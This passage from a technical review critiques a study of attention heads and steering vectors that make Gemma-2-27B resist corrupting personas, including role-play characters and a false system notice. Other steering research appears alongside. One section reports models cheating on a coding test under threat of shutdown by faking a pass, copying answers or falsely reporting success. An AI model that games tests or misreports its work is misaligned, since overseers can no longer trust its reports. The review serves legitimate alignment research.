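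The main difference held in the combined results from 15 models and appeared again with new problems. However, the heads were selected afresh for the new problems, so this repeats the general finding but doesn't test whether the original heads keep their roles. The random heads may also write less to the residual stream than the selected ones. Five random draws are few for judging any one group size, so the regression over all the sizes is better evidence than the result at any single size.

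Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used more random draws to test whole circuits. For each of four published circuits in trained transformers, including the one for Mary and John, they compared the effect of removing it with the effects of removing 100 random circuits of the same size. A circuit passes their test only if there is strong evidence that removing it does more damage than 90% of random removals, which in practice means more damage than at least 96 of the 100.

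All four circuits passed the comparison with random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. One of them, a circuit for completing Python documentation, failed when the random circuits could include any part of the model. For two of the others, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit when the researchers replaced outputs with those from similar prompts, but not when they used zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage done by removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

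To test for unnecessary connections, they add random paths to a circuit, remove connections from those paths, and use the resulting changes to decide what counts as negligible. They also apply the Bonferroni correction. A similar baseline would be useful in head experiments. Singh's cutoff of 0.02 is not based on one.

Head studies already use several of these checks, though rarely all of them together.

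| Check | Studies that used it | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads or circuits | Izawa and colleagues; Yin, Han and Li; Studdiford and Lupyan; Shi and colleagues | Damage that any removal or push would cause |
| Heads chosen on some prompts and tested on others | Gautam and colleagues; *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* | Heads selected by luck |
| The same measurements on a second dataset | Zhou and colleagues; Michel and colleagues | Effects limited to one set of prompts |
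| Correction for many tests | Shi and colleagues | Large effects found by testing many components |

Singh's training experiment has good controls, including random rewards and a larger set of stories, but the paper reports none of the checks in this table for the attention heads.

### How stable circuit findings are

Research on other tasks gives some idea of what repeating a search would find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated automatic circuit searches in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were choosing the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing a later year. They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

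$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Bootstrap resampling draws prompts from the original set at random, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561 with this method, 0.790 with newly generated datasets, and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Resampling is supposed to imitate collecting new data, so its lower overlap is puzzling, and 0.561 may overstate how unstable the circuits are.

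Changing the method sometimes had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings for the later-year task gave a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the reference circuit. Two laboratories using different settings could therefore report almost entirely different circuits for the same model and task.

Part of this instability comes from the quick approximation that the searches use in place of real interventions. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of every connection. The standard deviation of these exact effects across prompts was often about half the average effect. With that much variation, 30 prompts would estimate an average to within about 9%. With the approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

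Singh measured removals directly, so approximation error isn't a concern. But an effect that comes from one changed answer in 30 has a standard deviation more than five times its average, far above the ratio of one half that Méloux and colleagues found. Their tasks use continuous scores that shift a little on most prompts, whereas a story's score changes only when the model picks a different action. Averaging the ratings of the four actions, weighted by the model's probability of choosing each one, would let every story contribute and might make estimates from 30 stories much more precise.

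Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples before calling a circuit stable. Singh could apply this to the head labels by resampling the 30 stories, recomputing the averages and checking which heads keep their labels. This wouldn't require running the model again, because the experiment already produced a score for every head on every story.

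Whether another model would have the same heads is a separate question. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models repeatedly from different random starting points, up to 50 times for each design. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and similarity fell as prompts got longer. The residual stream was more stable than the heads.

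These results concern where heads attend, not the effect of removing them, and the models are far smaller than Gemma-2-27B. Still, the results make it doubtful that a list of compliance heads from one model would apply to another trained from scratch. Versions of Gemma that share their original training are more likely to have matching heads, because they start from identical parameters. If Singh's five seeds are separate training runs, as the paper describes them, repeating the 160 removals in a second trained version would show whether the same heads take on the same roles.

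## Whether one direction can shift alignment without suppressing particular behaviours

Singh also added a single vector to the activations of Gemma-2-27B before moral training, without removing heads or changing parameters, to see how much of the training's effect it could reproduce. At the best strength, the vector reproduced 83% of training's average gain in resistance to personas. Singh reports that it did far less against the named character, and infers that one direction can raise alignment in general but can't suppress the particular heads that make a model go along with a role. Singh bases this inference on comparing two percentages that measure different things.

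### Steering the untrained model

The vector is the difference-in-means direction described in the first section. It is the trained version's average activation at layer 21 on prompts with a persona, minus the untrained version's. Singh computed it from the last token of each prompt and added it at every token of the untrained model. Singh tested this on all 205 stories, without a persona and with each of the five personas.

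| Strength | Score without a persona | Average score with a persona | Mean worsening | ETHICS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.236 | +0.173 | 78.0% |
| 500 | 0.066 | 0.205 | +0.139 | 78.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.172 | +0.107 | 78.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.059 | 0.113 | +0.054 | 74.5% |
| 4,000 | 0.084 | 0.100 | +0.016 | 72.5% |
| 8,000 | 0.126 | 0.133 | +0.007 | 48.0% |
| 16,000 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.000 | 50.0% |

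(Lower scores are more ethical. The third column is the sum of the two published figures on either side of it.)

The trained version's mean worsening is 0.030, so at a strength of 2,000 steering achieves this share of training's gain:

$$\frac{0.173 - 0.054}{0.173 - 0.030} \approx 83\%$$

The effect is much larger than the noise. At strengths of 2, 20 and 80, which are too small to matter, the mean worsening varied between 0.166 and 0.177 with no trend.

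However, mean worsening is misleading at high strengths. It reaches its ideal value of zero at 16,000, where none of the 205 answers were readable, and at 8,000, 140 were unreadable. The average score with a persona is lowest at 4,000, but at that strength the model also chooses less ethically without a persona. A strength of 2,000 is therefore a sensible compromise, though Singh chose it using the same stories used to report the result. The direction also came from those stories, with the same five personas. An average over 1,025 prompts is unlikely to depend much on any one story, but the experiment doesn't show whether the direction would work against other personas.

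ETHICS accuracy fell by 3.5 points at the chosen steering strength, a net loss of seven correct answers out of 200. Training lowered it by about 11 points. Steering may provide most of the robustness with less damage to ordinary moral judgement, but confirming this would take more than 200 questions.

Singh checked whether any large change to the activations would have the same effect. He first tried a different direction, the trained model's average activation with a persona minus its average without one, and it had no effect at comparable strengths. Adding the original vector only at the last token also had no effect. Other layers were less effective than layer 21, although Singh compared them only at a strength of 1,000, not 2,000. Steering at layer 21 lowered the mean worsening to 0.107, while layer 18 gave 0.190, layer 24 gave 0.167, and layers 12 and 36 had no effect.

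The failure at layer 24 is surprising, because a vector added after layer 21 is still in the residual stream after layer 24, along with whatever layers 22 to 24 have computed from it. If Singh added the same vector in both places, much of the improvement in choices must come from what those layers compute. The comparison is less informative if each layer had its own direction, or if activations have a much larger norm at one layer than at the other.

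### Recalculating the result for the named character

Singh reports that steering recovered only 29% against the named character and about 94% of training's gain against the other four personas. The 29% is the fall from the untrained score of 0.280 to the steered score of 0.198, as a share of 0.280. The 83% and the 94% are meant to be shares of what training achieved. Putting every persona on that second scale requires the trained scores as well:

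$$\text{share of training's gain} = \frac{S_{\text{untrained}} - S_{\text{steered}}}{S_{\text{untrained}} - S_{\text{trained}}}$$

| Persona | Untrained | Steered | Trained | Fall as a share of the untrained score | Share of training's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical results over principles | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.051 | 51% | 64% |
| Famous expert | 0.234 | 0.097 | 0.051 | 59% | 75% |
| Named character | 0.280 | 0.198 | 0.167 | 29% | 73% |
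| False system notice | 0.257 | 0.072 | 0.054 | 72% | 91% |
| "Immoral" choice is really moral | 0.154 | 0.076 | 0.052 | 51% | 76% |

(The published average implies the trained score of 0.051 for the famous expert. The last column is this report's own arithmetic.)

On this scale, steering achieves 73% of training's gain against the named character and 77% against the other four together. The named character is no longer the hardest case for steering, since the persona that favours practical results has a lower share. The scale that produced the 83% subtracts each version's score without a persona, and it narrows the gap further, to 83% for the named character and 84% for the others. Neither calculation gives a share close to 94%. The comparison isn't exact, because an error of 0.007 in the steered score, about the variation between runs of the untrained model, would move the named character's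 share by six points. But neither calculation shows the large contrast that Singh set out to explain.

The 29% is low mainly because training itself did little against the named character, cutting that score by 40%, compared with 77% for the other four. A vector computed from what training changed is unlikely to do more than training did. The named character still worsens the score by 0.139 after steering and by 0.122 after training. Training isn't limited to one direction, since the trained model's activations differ from the first layer on, so steering with a single vector can explain only the difference of 0.017.

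Singh is right that role-play is the main unsolved problem, since the named character accounts for about half of the worsening left after steering. But the proposed explanation, that one direction captures the combined signal at layer 21 and can't suppress individual compliance heads, relies on results from two versions of the model. The 38 compliance heads and 25 alignment heads come from the trained version, but steering was applied to the untrained one, and a head that matters in one version may have little effect in the other.

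Removing the compliance heads from the untrained model, with and without the steering vector, would test the explanation. If the vector does not affect those heads, removing them should make the steered model's choices much better than steering alone does.

### What a fixed vector changes inside the model

One part of Singh's explanation follows from the architecture. A vector added after layer 21 can't affect the output of heads in layers 1 to 21 while the model processes the prompt. Four of the five strongest compliance heads are in layers 12 and 21, so steering can't change their output at this stage and can only outweigh it in later layers. Once the model starts generating text, even the early heads' output can change, because they also process the new words, such as reasoning that begins with compassion.

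Later heads do change immediately. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, worked out what happens to a head when someone adds fixed vectors to its queries, keys and values. Adding $\alpha s$ to the residual stream does all three at once in the next layer, if one leaves out normalisation and the encoding of token positions. The change to the values adds the same vector to the head's output on every prompt, as in Cheng and colleagues' derivation. The change to the keys has no effect, because it raises or lowers all of a token's attention scores equally and softmax ignores that. The change to the queries moves attention between any two earlier tokens $j$ and $m$:

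$$\frac{A'_{ij}}{A'_{im}} = \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(W_Q s)\cdot(k_j - k_m)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

If a head attends equally to two tokens and the exponent is 1, the weights go from 50% each to 73% and 27%. A fixed vector can therefore have different effects on different prompts. It could even suppress a later compliance head by drawing its attention away from the words that describe the character. So Singh's claim that one direction can't suppress single heads is right for the earlier layers but too strong for layers 24 and 36. It is unknown how much this effect on attention matters in Gemma-2-27B. For refusal in smaller models, Cheng and colleagues found that changes in attention patterns accounted for only about a tenth of the effect of steering.

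A simpler reason why steering might fail against a persona is that the persona pushes harder than the vector. Let $M(x)$ be how strongly the model prefers a worse action to a better one on prompt $x$, and $g(x)$ how much one unit of the vector reduces that preference:

$$M'(x) = M(x) - \alpha\, g(x)$$

The choice changes only if $\alpha\,g(x)$ exceeds $M(x)$. Suppose a mild persona produces $M(x)$ values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four stories, and a strong one produces 3, 5, 7 and 9. Without steering, the model picks the worse action in all eight cases, so both personas get the same score. A shift of 4.5 corrects all four choices under the mild persona but only one under the strong one. A shift of 9.5 would correct all eight, provided the model could still write sensibly.

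This account doesn't require opposed groups of heads. It would also explain why training works less well with the named character, if training also shifts preferences by a limited amount. The untrained model's scores can't confirm or refute the account, because they record only which action the model chose, not how strongly it preferred that action. The probabilities of the four actions before steering would show whether the named character has a stronger effect on the model's preferences.

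### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average improvement can also hide cases where steering makes things worse. Tan, Chanin and colleagues looked for such cases in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's stated character and values. They steered Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-chat with difference-in-means vectors at seven strengths, some negative. For each question, they subtracted the raw score of the other answer from that of the answer that displays the trait, then fitted a line to this difference against steering strength. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

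The slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Part of the variation came from the format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, although Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when computing the vectors. Singh's stories also end in a choice between listed actions, so the steering is worth repeating with the actions in a different order. Counting the stories that got worse at a strength of 2,000 would be just as useful, and the existing results should be enough to do it.

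Tan and colleagues also tried their vectors with new prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Most vectors that had worked before still worked, though usually less well. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This is a problem for using steering against personas, because a successful persona makes the unsteered model behave very differently.

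Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why some traits are harder to steer, using 36 of these sets and Llama-2-7b-chat. Each pair of contrasting answers gives its own difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the trait. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests a way of checking Singh's explanation that needs no further steering. For each persona prompt $x$, one can compare the change that training made with the average direction $d$:

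$$\text{agreement}(x) = \cos\big(h^{\text{trained}}_{21}(x) - h^{\text{untrained}}_{21}(x),\; d\big)$$

Singh already recorded both activations for all 1,025 prompts. Much lower agreement under the named character would be better evidence that one direction fits role-play poorly than the 29% figure is. It would also be a good reason to try Singh's suggestion of a subspace of two to eight dimensions built from these per-prompt differences.

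Singh's existing evidence of a poor fit comes from a detection test. A layer-21 direction derived from the other four personas separated activations under the named character from normal ones by 4.6 standard deviations, compared with 7.5 to 9.7 when one of the other personas was left out instead. A cutoff halfway between two bell curves with averages 4.6 standard deviations apart would misclassify only about one case in a hundred, though Singh calls this result a failure.

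A direction that predicts a behaviour doesn't necessarily control it. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post about Gemma-2-2B by an independent researcher, describes directions that, within a given setting, predicted whether the model would cheat on a coding task. Subtracting them while the model wrote did not consistently reduce cheating. Singh similarly found that the direction separating persona prompts from normal ones had no effect as a steering vector.

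The same post reports that a single vector can have opposite effects on closely related tasks. The vector combined two difference-in-means directions, one for calmness and one for confidence. In each task, the model had one last attempt at a coding test and faced shutdown if it failed. It could cheat, but the method available differed between versions of the task.

| Way to cheat | Cheating without steering | Steering towards calm and confident | Steering away |
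|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable that fakes a pass | 26% | 44% | 4% |
| Copy the answer from a stored file | 46% | 8% | 0% |
| Send a false report of success | 56% | 43% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 50 replies. The rise from 26% to 44% is a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance, but the fall from 46% to 8% is nearly five. On the second task, steering in either direction nearly eliminated cheating, which looks more like disruption than control of a trait. The source is weak because the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited by language models, and because the two models that judged the replies agreed only moderately about what counted as cheating. Still, the unevenness fits Tan and colleagues' results, and it is a reason not to assume that a vector tested on one kind of ethical choice will help with another.

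### Effects on other behaviours

Besides resistance to personas, Singh checked only the choices without a persona and the ETHICS questions. Steering usually changes other behaviours too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, ranging from concise answers to the detection of harmful intent. About 50 of the vectors in each model reliably changed the intended behaviour. With each of these, they generated replies to 96 prompts at five strengths, and a separate model rated every reply for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

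After correction for the number of tests, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 pairs for each vector. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so general disruption isn't the cause. These figures describe the change across the whole range of strengths at which the text remained sound, and a mild intervention would have smaller effects.

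Most side effects followed a few patterns. One pattern, in which replies became either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer, explained about 64% of the variation. Vectors also differed in how many other behaviours they affected. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative affected 36, while steering for the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

Ong and colleagues found that the angle between a steering direction and the refusal direction did not predict how much refusal would change, so steering along a nearly perpendicular direction isn't necessarily safe. Steering effects can also be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two vectors is the same whichever one is added, so it can't predict effects with opposite signs.

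Harmless role-play is the most important place to check for side effects of Singh's vector. The vector comes only from prompts with a corrupting persona, and the trained model may have learned in part to ignore any character the instructions assign. If so, adding the vector would suppress a particular behaviour, role-play, and the model would play a kind teacher as poorly as a schemer. Rating how well the steered model stays in character, for both good and bad characters, would show whether this happens.

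*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, including fine-tuning and plain instructions in the prompt. The study measured how clearly replies expressed a given concept, and how each method affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. Any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written for the purpose also caused more side effects overall. For most methods, increasing the strength increased both the expression of the concept and the side effects. One of the strongest methods used a gate to vary the amount of steering from token to token. In the 9B model, it raised expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures.

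The concepts in that comparison are mostly topics and features of text, which are easy to ask for in a prompt. Resisting a persona is different because the persona is also an instruction, so a defence in the prompt has to compete with it. In the untrained Gemma-2-27B, Singh's safety instruction lowered the score under the named character by only 5%, while steering lowered it by 29%. Under the false system notice, the instruction made the choices worse, raising the score from 0.201 to 0.270, whereas steering cut the score by 72%. However, Singh tested the instruction on 30 stories and the vector on 205. Singh also tuned the vector's strength but tried only one instruction, and a fair comparison would put as much effort into the prompt.

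### Steering only when a condition holds

If the trouble with a fixed vector is that it acts on every prompt, one remedy is to add it only when it's needed. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a second vector $c$ as a switch. They compute $c$ from harmful and harmless prompts, in much the same way as a steering vector, and compare it with the model's activation $h$ while the model reads the request:

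$$h \leftarrow h + f\big(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the refusal vector, $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is the cosine similarity. The function $f$ is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. The model evaluates $f$ once, on the prompt, and if the result is 1, it adds $v$ at every later step.

Lee and colleagues tested this in seven chat models with 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The table gives the share of requests that three of the models refused.

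| Model | Requests | No steering | Refusal vector always added | Added on condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | Harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| | Harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | Harmful | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| | Harmless | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | Harmful | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| | Harmless | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

Across all seven models, the plain vector raised refusals of harmless requests to between 46% and 99%, while adding the condition kept them at 2% to 7%. With the plain vector, Qwen 1.5 32B refused harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate. The steering's selectivity therefore comes more from the condition than from the refusal vector.

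However, the test was fairly easy. The harmless requests were everyday tasks, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and came from the same collection as the harmless examples used for $c$. Innocent questions that sound dangerous would be harder to separate from harmful requests. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when distinguishing between categories of request. Restricting a model to one category worked better for hate speech, which is unlike the other categories, than for legal opinions, which are more similar to the others.

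Singh's vector could be applied only when a persona is present, because layer-21 activations with and without a persona are easy to tell apart. This would leave ordinary prompts unchanged and avoid the loss on ETHICS. It would also allow stronger steering for personas, but the gain would be modest, since doubling the strength from 2,000 to 4,000 lowered the average score with a persona only from 0.113 to 0.100. The condition would also have to distinguish corrupting characters from harmless ones, which a general persona detector doesn't do.

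### Steering selected heads

Another way to limit side effects is to steer a few heads and leave the rest of the stream alone. This is close to Singh's proposal to strengthen alignment heads and suppress compliance heads. Its success depends on choosing the right heads.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose them by copying outputs between runs. They write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as asking for a reply in prose or in verse, and collect the model's full reply to each. They then run the model on the original prompt $x$, replace one head's output $o_h$ with its output $o_h^{c}$ on the contrasting prompt, and measure how far this favours the contrasting reply $r_c$ over the original reply $r_o$:

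$$\text{IE}(h) = \log p(r_c \mid x,\, o_h \leftarrow o_h^{c}) - \log p(r_o \mid x,\, o_h \leftarrow o_h^{c})$$

Using whole replies avoids relying on a single word such as "Sorry". The researchers rank all heads by this score and steer the top few percent. For comparison, they rank heads by the effect of setting each head's output to zero, by how well a linear probe on the head predicts the behaviour, and at random. The table gives the average success of difference-in-means steering on the selected heads.

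| Model and aim | Copied outputs | Outputs set to zero | Linear probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, more refusal | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-14B, less sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-14B, verse instead of prose | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-13B, more refusal | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Heads chosen by copying outputs beat random heads in every row, so the location of the intervention matters. The averages probably understate this effect because they include settings that steer half or all of the heads, where the ranking matters little or not at all. No single method of choosing heads was best throughout. In the refusal task, success means that the model hesitates more over harmless requests, so these figures measure how strongly the intervention changes behaviour, not how selectively.

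Torop and colleagues steer at a finer level, changing the queries and values inside selected heads. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, their method did best in 13 of 16 comparisons with other steering methods, on traits such as seeking power, seeking wealth and accepting correction. The largest margin over the next best method was 19.1%. Adjusting queries and values separately allows combinations that a vector in the residual stream can't produce, because that vector changes both in a fixed proportion.

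Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered Qwen-14B towards refusal by overwriting head outputs with an average from contrasting prompts. This succeeded at a rate of 0.48 with heads chosen by copying, 0.20 with random heads, and 0.08 with heads chosen by zeroing. A head whose removal changes behaviour is evidently not always a good place to steer the model. Singh labelled the alignment and compliance heads by zeroing them, so a fairer trial of head-level steering would choose the heads again, by copying their outputs from runs without the character into runs with it.
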